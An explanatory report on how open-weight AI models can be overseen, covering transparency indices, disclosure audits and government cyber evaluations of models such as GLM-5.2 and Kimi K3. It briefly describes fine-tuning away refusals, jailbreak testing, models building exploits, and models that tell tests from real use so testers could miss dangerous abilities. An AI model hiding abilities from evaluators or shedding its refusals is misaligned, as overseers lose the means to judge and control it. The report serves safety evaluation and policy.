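# How the transparency of developers and downstream users affects oversight of open-weight AI models

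## What open-weight models are and what overseers need to know about them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer feeds the model vast amounts of text or other data, and the training procedure changes the weights step by step until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The weights determine almost everything the finished model can do, so anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model themselves. Otherwise, they have to send requests to the company that keeps the weights, as everyone who uses the models behind ChatGPT does.

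The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its large language model Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026. Twelve days later, on 4 November, it posted the weights on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website where people publish and download models) (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). This changed what overseers, the regulators, safety institutes and independent researchers who monitor AI models from outside, could find out. Before 4 November, they had one company to ask about the model's users. Afterwards, no company could give a full answer, but overseers could download the model and examine it themselves.

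Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people who work with open weights alter a base model that somebody else trained. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists the usual methods. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, such as text in a language that the original model handled badly. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model smaller and lets it run on cheaper machines. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little, and merging combines several models into one. Only fine-tuning needs new data, and all of these methods take far less money and skill than training from scratch. A user can also fine-tune away a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests and distribute the altered copy.

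A model made in any of these ways is a derivative, and it can have derivatives of its own. A community account called Unsloth ranked third among the sources on which other people build, behind Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's models, according to Hugging Face's summer figures, as quoted by Constellation Research. Unsloth publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies of models that other organisations trained, so a model built on one of its files may well descend from a Qwen model. A model's lineage is the chain of models and datasets from which it descends.

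### From closed to open-source

A developer can keep a model to itself or offer access through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. NTIA describes options between these and full public release, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages so that problems have time to show up. An open-weight release puts the weights on the public internet under a licence. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, uses Amazon's own licence, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory. Some licences include an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids, but NTIA warned that such terms can be hard to enforce.

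Open-source release is at the far end. The developer publishes the weights, the code and enough about the training data for an outsider to study and rebuild the model, under terms that allow any use. People use the term loosely. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro open-source, then explains that in AI the term primarily means open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which has long defined the term for software, and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Releasing everything is possible, though, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code.

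A developer can be open in what it releases without being transparent in what it discloses. About half of the leading models on Hugging Face come with no information about the hardware used to train them, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn figures. Anyone can download these models, but outsiders cannot know for certain what hardware the companies used. Some companies do the reverse, keeping their weights private but publishing long, candid accounts of their tests.

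### One request, followed to its end

When a person asks a closed model to find the weak point in a piece of software, the request goes to servers that the developer runs or rents, and the model computes its answer there. The developer can therefore record the account, the time, the request, the answer and whether an automatic filter raised an alarm. It can also compare the request with what the same account asked last week, and it can close the account. An overseer sees these records only if the developer shares them, but it knows that the developer has them.

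Suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model. The operator of the hub can log the download, but the person can then enter the question into a program on their own machine without having to send any data elsewhere. A record of the exchange exists only if that program keeps one. The developer learns nothing, and if the person copies the file for a friend, there is no download record for the friend's copy. NTIA counts this as both a benefit and a drawback. A hospital can use the model without sending patients' data to an AI company, but that also means no AI company can watch for misuse.

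Many people do neither of these things and instead use an open-weight model through an inference host, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access. This produces plenty of records, but the developer often doesn't hold them. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many models, handled 210 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in the week ending 22 November 2026, and that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek ranked first and second. OpenRouter could publish that ranking because the traffic passes through its systems. However, hosts don't necessarily keep everything they can record. According to TrustList, Amazon offers Ergo on its own hosting service with zero data retention, which suits customers with confidential information but would hinder an investigator who arrived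 a month later.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model through a host | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can record the request and the reply | The developer | The host | Only the user |
| Who can know that the user has access | The developer | The host | The hub, if the user downloaded the file there |
| Who can cut the user off | The developer | The host, though the user can go elsewhere | Nobody |

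The last row is about control, and the other two are about visibility, which is what an overseer can find out. An overseer can have one without the other. For example, the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. Visibility into the model itself was excellent because any researcher could download the weights and study them for as long as they liked, but neither Mistral nor any government could recall the copies.

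### Four things an overseer wants to know

Overseers of an open-weight model need to know what the model is and what it can do, where copies of it have gone, who has changed it and how, and what it is used for. Different parties hold the answers, and for some of these questions nobody has a complete answer.

The developer is best placed to explain what the model is, because only the developer knows what data went into it and which tests went badly. It usually does so in a model card, a document published with the model that describes how it was made and its abilities, limits and risks. Overseers can also check the model's abilities for themselves, because a safety institute can download the weights and run its own tests without asking permission. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real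 use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before deployment. If that happens, the developer of a closed model can still withdraw or patch it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The hub's operator knows about downloads of a model from its own site, and each host knows that it runs the model, but nobody can count the copies that people pass among themselves.

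Overseers can see changes to an open-weight model when the person who made them publishes the result and names the base model. 凤凰网科技 reported from Hugging Face's figures that Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November 2026, and an overseer can inspect every public one. If a bank fine-tunes Qwen on its own servers, its version isn't included in that number, and only the bank could describe what it changed.

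Use is the least visible of the four. The user knows how the model is being used, and so does the host if there is one and it keeps records. NTIA also points out that a model can be open at one stage and closed at the next, as when a company customises an open base model and sells the result as a closed product. The company then knows a good deal about its customers, but the customers and the original developer may not know that the product contains the open model.

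### The case that openness helps oversight, and the case that it hinders it

In 2024, while the US government was deciding what to do about open weights, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an analysis of what would follow if the government left them unregulated. The analysis remains a good overview of the disagreement. CSET concluded that open models can both complicate and promote oversight. In CSET's account, which effect is stronger depends on how transparent developers and users are, how open and accessible the models are, how widely they spread, and how much of the work takes place on common platforms where others can watch.

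CSET gave three reasons to think that openness helps oversight. First, many who build and use open models disclose more than the developers of closed ones; CSET named EleutherAI, a research group, among the supporters of transparency. Second, platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub host a large share of open models, along with information about who made them and when new fine-tuned versions appear. Third, a few rich companies train most of the popular base models, so an overseer can accomplish a lot by concentrating on those companies.

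CSET, however, observed that a developer cannot oversee how others use or fine-tune its open model, so the duty of disclosure falls on downstream users. Fine-tuned versions are often tested less rigorously than the original. Developers and users are scattered, some work in private, and governments find it hard to establish transparency norms at home and harder abroad. CSET also said that oversight will depend heavily on the honesty of downstream users, and that those with bad intentions will not be honest.

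The two lists conflict less than they seem to when compared against the four questions. The reasons for optimism are mostly about base models and published derivatives: what a model is, who made it, and who has openly changed it. The reasons for pessimism are mostly about private modification and use, so the two lists can both be right about the same model. They are connected by inheritance, which CSET listed among the ambiguous effects. If the developer of a base model doesn't disclose its training data, nobody who fine-tunes that model or its derivatives can disclose that data either. But disclosure by the base developer doesn't guarantee that derivatives will be transparent, because each modifier can still choose not to disclose their own changes.

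The point about dishonest users is strong against any scheme that relies on users volunteering information, but weaker against sources that don't depend on their goodwill, such as a host's records or tests on a published file. CSET proposed light disclosure requirements for organisations that release models, covering the general design, the resources used in training and the intended use. It also admitted that nobody had measured how much visibility into the open ecosystem exists or how much it helps.

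NTIA reached a similar conclusion in July 2024, after reading 332 public comments. It found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor open-weight models, by encouraging or, if appropriate, compelling audits and disclosures, and to be ready to act. NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this plan, which is that evidence for restricting a model might arise only after somebody has built or released one with the ability in question. That delay is a problem even with a closed model, but with an open-weight model it may be too late to act.

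### Which models lead now

In 2024, CSET listed Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft as the important base-model developers and wrote that the open ecosystem was mainly in the United States and allied countries. At the end of 2026, however, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives it 55 points on its index of ability and ranks it fourth among 215 open and closed models. EconoTimes reports the same rank but a score of 46 to 47, about 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models.

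When Amazon (2026) released Ergo, it published a comparison that put Kimi above its own product on two of the main tests, which makes the ranking easier to believe. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 per cent of tasks and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of the closed GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 69.5 per cent and Mistral Large 4 solved 59.1. On scientific work, GPT-6 Astra was far ahead, with 67.9 per cent against 35.7 for Kimi, 21.3 for Ergo and under 6 for GLM 5.3. In the blind votes by ordinary users that IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported in late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 29th, below the older Kimi K3 at 22nd, though only six points separated them.

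Open-weight models can also lead in usage or in the number of models derived from them, and each kind of lead calls for different oversight. DeepSeek's models carry the most traffic on OpenRouter, and Qwen has the most derivatives. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer, so most people who want it will go through a host, and hosts can keep records. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, gathered likes on Hugging Face faster than any model before it. It is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its use is harder to see because people can run it on their own computers. Its roughly 27 billion weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each, which fits on a good consumer graphics card.

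CSET's reasoning about a handful of developers still partly holds, because a few companies train the base models that matter. But regulators in Washington or Brussels cannot easily summon Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu.

CSET also warned against assuming that open models would always trail closed ones by a wide margin, and NTIA asked the government to track the delay. Current estimates vary with the test. Hugging Face's autumn figures put the delay at two to five months, according to 凤凰网科技. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones. The longer figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar tasks, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have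 seen. By these estimates, an overseer who learns that a closed model has acquired a dangerous ability has two to ten months before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

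## What developers disclose about the models they release

Before testing anything, an overseer can read what the developer has published. How much there is to read differs enormously between companies. Since 2023, researchers from several American universities have measured the difference with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other models and products.)

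### How the index works

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored one flagship model from each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, its tests and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Written criteria determine what earns a point. For example, a company earns the hardware point by stating that it trained on 800 NVIDIA H100 chips, but not by naming the chip alone.

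For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford CRFM team asked 23 companies for a report that addressed every indicator. Seven agreed, or 30 per cent, down from 74 per cent a year earlier, according to the project's own results page. Microsoft and Nvidia declined, Zhipu did not reply, and one company said that its team was too busy. The Stanford team then wrote reports for six companies that it considered too important to leave out, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Team members searched company websites, papers, code repositories and regulatory filings, with a Chinese speaker covering the Chinese documents, and an AI agent searched the same sources. The agent found extra material on about 13 indicators per company and missed material that people had found on about eight, so even specialists who spend weeks looking can easily overlook public disclosures.

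Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. They settled the rest by discussion and sent every company its draft scores. Companies could contest a score or supply new information. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points.

### The 2025 scores

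Companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, with 72 and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models, averaging 27 per cent of the available points. They averaged 49 per cent for what happens after release, where some points go to documents that most companies publish anyway, such as acceptable use policies.

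The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Most of the sharp fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only about six points, while the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) scored between 14 and 32. Even the six-point drop is hard to interpret, because the team also made the criteria stricter. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged.

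Some companies disclosed less about their newer models. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither gave the same information about its newer model in 2025. In its 2024 report, Meta said it used 16,000 chips for training. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report.

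Meta topped the first edition with 54 points but scored 31 two years later. When the first edition came out, The Decoder's article *Foundation Model Transparency Index shows lack of transparency among AI companies* quoted Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, as saying that nobody should treat Meta's score as the target and that companies should aim for 80, 90 or 100.

Stanford HAI announced the 2025 edition on 9 December of that year in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). It still appeared to be the latest edition in early December 2026, so newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo have no score.

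### Do open developers disclose more?

On average, the five companies with open-weight flagship models disclose more than the eight with closed ones. They averaged 50 overall, compared with 35 for the closed companies, and scored higher in each of the three groups of indicators. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for the whole lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, and Wan and colleagues count them among the most influential open developers. The median score is lower for the open developers (32) than for the closed ones (37).

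The type of customer a company serves is a better predictor of its transparency score than its release policy. Wan and colleagues classed a company as business-focused if it offers its flagship model through an API and has no consumer app.

| | Open-weight flagship | Closed flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Business-focused | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66 | Writer 72, Amazon 39 |
| Consumer-focused or mixed | DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |

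In the bottom row, open and closed developers average nearly the same, at 30 and 28. In the top row, open developers are well ahead, but four companies are too few to support a general conclusion.

Open developers disclose more about the model itself. All five met at least three of the four indicators on the model's size, design and origins, while six of the eight closed developers met none. An overseer shouldn't give them too much credit for this, because anyone who downloads the weights can work out the size and much of the design. Developers also get one of the 100 points just for releasing the weights.

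The big open developers disclose less about risk than the leading closed ones. Alibaba met none of the five risk indicators, and DeepSeek and Meta met one each, while Anthropic and OpenAI met three each. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their model's risks before release and published the results when it came out. These gaps matter more for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta because they cannot withdraw a model's weights once they have released them.

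Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also scored zero on usage data. This is partly a result of releasing the weights, but the 2025 rules still give a company the point if it says it lacks a piece of information and names who has it. IBM, which also releases its weights, told the team that it lacks usage information from the businesses that deploy its models, and it earned four of the five usage points.

Who wrote each report also skews the comparison. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. A company that writes its own report can include information it never published before. The team wrote the reports for Alibaba and DeepSeek, so their scores mostly reflect what they had already made public. Both might have scored higher if they had taken part. Meta wrote its own report and still finished a point below DeepSeek.

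### What carries over from one release to the next

The index is a poor guide to trends because its indicators and the companies it covers keep changing. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026), an audit, applied the same 24 of the index's indicators to 41 entries from 17 model families. Each entry is a model or a group of models released together. All 24 indicators concern pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, before the developer trains it to follow instructions. ChatGPT drafted the scores from the developers' own documents, and both authors checked every score. The second author could see the first one's decisions, so the check was not fully independent.

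The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.07. The best open-weight entry scored 10, lower than the worst fully open one, which scored 14. Mixtral 8x7B scored 1, although anyone could download and study it.

Part of this gap results from how the models were classified, as Islam and Zaman point out. They classed a model as fully open if outsiders had substantial access to its training code and to its data, or to enough information to reproduce it. Two of the 24 indicators cover much the same things, and all 14 fully open entries met both, while no open-weight entry met either. Four more indicators cover licensed data and data from the developer's own users, and a developer can earn these points by stating plainly that it used none. At least 13 of the 14 fully open entries earned each of the four points, compared with one or two of the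 27 open-weight entries. Together, the six indicators account for about half the gap. On the other 18, the fully open entries still average about 10 points and the open-weight entries 5.

All 14 fully open entries described their data well enough for an outsider to obtain it, but none of the releases that Mozilla checked did. The choice of models probably explains the difference. Most of the 14 come from research projects, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Apertus from a Swiss consortium. The open-weight models that most people use come from companies that keep their data private.

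Even the fully open developers left gaps in their documents. None of the 14 gave a full breakdown of the languages in the training data, and only three gave one by subject or source. No entry in either group reported the overlap between test questions and training data for every test its developer cited. Without that figure, an overseer cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had memorized the answer.

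Islam and Zaman also made 24 comparisons between successive releases within ten model families. Scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. In the 20 comparisons from open-weight families, scores fell in ten and rose in five.

Successive versions of Meta's Llama scored 10, 6 and 8 points for disclosure. Meta's report on Llama 1 named seven data sources and gave the share of each. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67 per cent, and C4, a filtered version of that archive, supplied 15 per cent. The rest came from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Researchers who wanted to know whether the model had been trained on a particular document therefore knew which sources to check. For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources and didn't say how it had processed them. Llama 2 lost seven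 of the points Llama 1 had earned and gained three others, which brought its score to 6.

With Llama 3.1, Meta again described the processing in detail and gave the number of chips, which raised the score to 8. It divided the data into four broad categories (50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text) but did not restore the list of sources. Meta therefore disclosed a good deal about how it cleaned its data but very little about where the data came from. The Llama sequence ends there because Islam and Zaman normally required a technical report, and Llama 4 never had one. That requirement probably makes their sample better documented than open-weight models in general.

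A zero in these scores means that the documents fell short of the criterion, though the developer may have done the work and even published some of it. Meta disclosed that it had budgeted 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for pretraining Llama 3.1. That figure is useful to a regulator, but Islam and Zaman gave Meta a zero for compute because the report did not explain how Meta had measured or estimated it. Meta also received a zero for checking whether tests overlapped with its training data, because it checked only some of the important tests.

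DeepSeek's models now top OpenRouter's traffic ranking, but their scores have fallen by half, running 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 across successive models. The second and third models kept their points partly because Islam and Zaman could rely on the paper about the first one, which they did only when a later document explicitly said that the old information still applied. With V3, DeepSeek disclosed the hardware but no longer described its data processing fully enough for credit. V3.2 lost the hardware point, and V4-Flash lost the point for stating which earlier models, if any, it derived from. V4-Flash kept points only for disclosing the size of its training data, the stages of training and the objective of each stage.

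DeepSeek may not have changed its practices, since the score would fall even if it prepared V3's data exactly as it had prepared V2's but didn't say so. Some of the decline could also come from the scoring method, because Islam and Zaman scored whatever documents were available in 2026, and older models have had longer to accumulate them. They recommend that developers publish a short record with each release showing which earlier descriptions still hold and which have changed. This would take developers little work, and overseers would no longer have to guess what an omission means.

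An unchanged total score can also hide losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, with 14 points in common. OLMo 3 gained points for its web crawler, the make-up of its data by subject and its hardware, but lost points for the amount of compute, the supplier of that compute and the models from which it was derived. Overseers can therefore learn more about where OLMo 3's data came from, but less about its compute, which some laws use to decide which models they cover. In the other six comparisons with unchanged totals, no indicator changed. The totals for Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi 3 rose despite losses on individual indicators.

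### Why companies withhold information and why some disclose it

Developers that describe their training data can make themselves easier to sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues argue that such litigation discourages companies from saying what they trained on. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to disclose its licensed data sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

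Companies most readily cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with a standard sentence about proprietary information and competitive advantage. Google, more specifically, warned that details about training data could help someone poison that data by planting harmful material where the developer will collect it. It also argued that an attacker or a competitor could work out how Google builds its systems by combining the amount of compute with a model's parameter count and design.

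Google's second argument is much weaker for an open-weight model, because the weights reveal the model's size and most of its design. Only the data and training methods remain secret. Disclosure also does not always conflict with security. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights against theft, although one might expect this to be among the most sensitive subjects.

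Companies also have a legal reason not to publish bad test results, because evidence of a danger helps anyone who later sues over it. Results that show a model's abilities, however, help to sell it. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model can do, but only four published risk tests at release.

Disclosure also takes work. Companies had four weeks to prepare a report for the index, with up to two more on request, and needed answers from many internal teams. This is a much greater burden for a small laboratory than for Google.

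Business customers seem to give developers the strongest reason to disclose. A bank that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the data and the tests before it signs. IBM advertises its Granite models on these grounds. It also broke down the cost of its Granite 3 8B model, about $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final pretraining run and the training that followed.

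IBM's example shows that a company can publish such information and stay in business, but IBM probably had less to lose than the leading laboratories do. Its Granite 3 8B is small by their standards, and Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute were the most secretive about it.

Customer pressure to disclose is also weakest for open-weight models, where overseers most need it. Someone who downloads a Qwen or DeepSeek model for free has no contract to negotiate and no one to ask. Reputation helps only a little. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see no benefit in a high one.

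Research groups often release a model so that other people can reproduce and study it, which requires the data and the code. Cerebras, whose model scored highest in the pretraining audit, at 18, makes its money from chips, so publishing complete instructions for training a model on them is presumably good advertising.

### Do the scores reward paperwork?

The index arguably measures how well a company fills in forms. Scores rose by almost ten points while the companies and the index team exchanged emails, although no model became safer or easier to inspect during that time. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the team's sample answers. Every indicator also has the same weight, so a company's organisation chart counts as much as a risk test. A developer with a good compliance department could therefore score higher than one that tests more carefully but writes less.

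Much of what companies report is information that outsiders didn't have before. In the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The index team has also tightened the criteria to exclude empty answers. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. To earn the points for reproducible tests, it must publish the code and the prompts. Wan and colleagues also looked at six indicators that a company can't meet through a report alone, because they require something public, such as released code or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports met an average of 4.6 of the six, compared with 3.5 for the others, so they were somewhat more open in practice too.

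The objection is right about the totals. IBM's score is three times as high as DeepSeek's, but that doesn't mean its model is three times as safe. The objection is much weaker against the individual answers, which are what an overseer would actually use. A regulator investigating a leak of medical records wants to know which sources a developer trained on, and 40 points for disclosing other things won't help with that.

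Companies can also disclose false information, and a disclosure score doesn't check for that. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Under the motto "trust but verify", they recommended that governments require companies to publish more, along with third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. (Bommasani is also a leader of the index, so the two works are not independent.) Outsiders can verify some of a developer's statements about an open-weight model by testing the weights, but statements about the training data are much harder to check without the data itself.

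## What outsiders can learn from the weights without the developer's help

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It advertised the model's coding ability but reported no test results on cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did not need Zhipu's help to run such tests. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. Its report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release.

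### Running the weights

To test what Zhipu's customers use, CAISI chose the version with weights stored at eight bits each, which Zhipu appears to serve. It then reran two of the developer's published tests to check that neither the compression nor CAISI's own settings had degraded the model's performance. On other mathematics tests, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Zhipu had published with the weights. A tester who overlooked the prompt would have underrated the model, so even outside testing depends a little on the developer's documentation.

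Zhipu rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two closed Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to keep the questions from Zhipu. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The gap to Opus 4.8 was narrower on a public coding test, whose questions Zhipu could have seen. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1.

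To test refusals, CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), without saying that the purpose was malicious. The model never refused. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Zhipu shipped it, not a copy with the refusals removed, and treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

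Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a copy of the model. Fine-tuning can raise a model's ability in a hazardous field, but the original training limits how far, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues noted in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a review of research from ETH Zurich. An overseer can therefore estimate the worst case by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, although the estimate covers only the methods the overseer tried.

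Weights also let researchers record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, and see which of them change when the model refuses. Such research has found that models use largely the same internal mechanism for refusing in every language but separate harmful requests from harmless ones less reliably outside English. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights for signs that one model was derived from the other. According to Zingg and colleagues, much of what researchers know about attacks on closed models came from work on open-weight ones.

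Downloaded weights stay the same, so an overseer can repeat a test a year later and know that any difference in the results comes from the test. Overseers can't be sure of this with a closed model, because the company behind it can replace it without telling outsiders.

### Adding the code and the data

The next level of release includes the code that prepared the data and trained the model. Spain's ALIA is the only model Zingg and colleagues name that has open weights and code but closed data. Its code lets an overseer see how the developer filtered the data and whether it tried to remove personal information. Developers may add training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), but nobody has settled which of these an open release must include.

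If the developer also publishes the training data, an overseer can search it for copyrighted books, medical records or instructions for making weapons. The overseer can also search for questions from well-known tests, and so work out how much the tests overlap with the training data, which the developers in Islam and Zaman's audit did not fully report. Outsiders can count how much text there is in each language. Jailbreaks succeed more often in languages that are rare in the training data, so overseers can use the count to decide where to test refusals hardest, though attackers can use it too.

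| What the developer offers | Examples | What outsiders can check at this level |
|---|---|---|
| An API only | GPT-5, Gemini 3 | Replies to prompts |
| Weights | Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 | Also behaviour after fine-tuning, and internal workings |
| Weights and code | ALIA | Also the published filtering and training methods |
| Weights, code and data | OLMo, Apertus 1.5 | Also the contents of the published data, and its overlap with tests |

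Published data can be less complete than it looks. Some developers release a list of web addresses instead of the text, and those pages can change or disappear. Part of the data also often comes from other models. For example, much of the mathematics and coding data that Nvidia used in the later training of its Nemotron models consists of answers generated by language models. A model can inherit traits from the model that generated its training data, but an overseer can read the answers and still not know how that model was trained.

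Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code and data produced the published weights. Anyone can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the two files bit by bit, but two training runs of a language model on the same data almost never produce identical weights. Few organisations could pay for a second run anyway. A method for checking the training itself has worked on models of about a billion weights, but it is too slow for the largest ones.

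Zingg and colleagues consider attested training more promising. The developer runs the training code inside a protected part of the chip. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of that code and signs it with a key certified by the chip maker. The code adds fingerprints of the data it read and the weights it produced. Outsiders can then compare the signed record with the files the developer published. They would have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. So far, researchers have demonstrated the method only for small models and for fine-tuning.

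### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks. The easiest were within reach of a data analyst, and the hardest were meant for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

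AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI concluded from the two sets of tests that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

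The four-month figure has better evidence behind it. AISI has only a few simulated networks, and when a model gets stuck partway through one, the testers cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the leap that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu's next model could, like Mythos Preview, build complete exploits on its own. News of GLM-5.3 had appeared in mid-August, about four months after Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has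 reason to stress the danger of rival models that lack safeguards. But GLM-5.3 also outperformed every other openly available model that the security firm Irregular had tested, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though it trailed the leading closed models.

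The institutes had to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 differently because its weights were not yet public. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their tests, and they based their overall rating of its cyber ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench.

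ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so gaps of two or three points between reports deserve little weight. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

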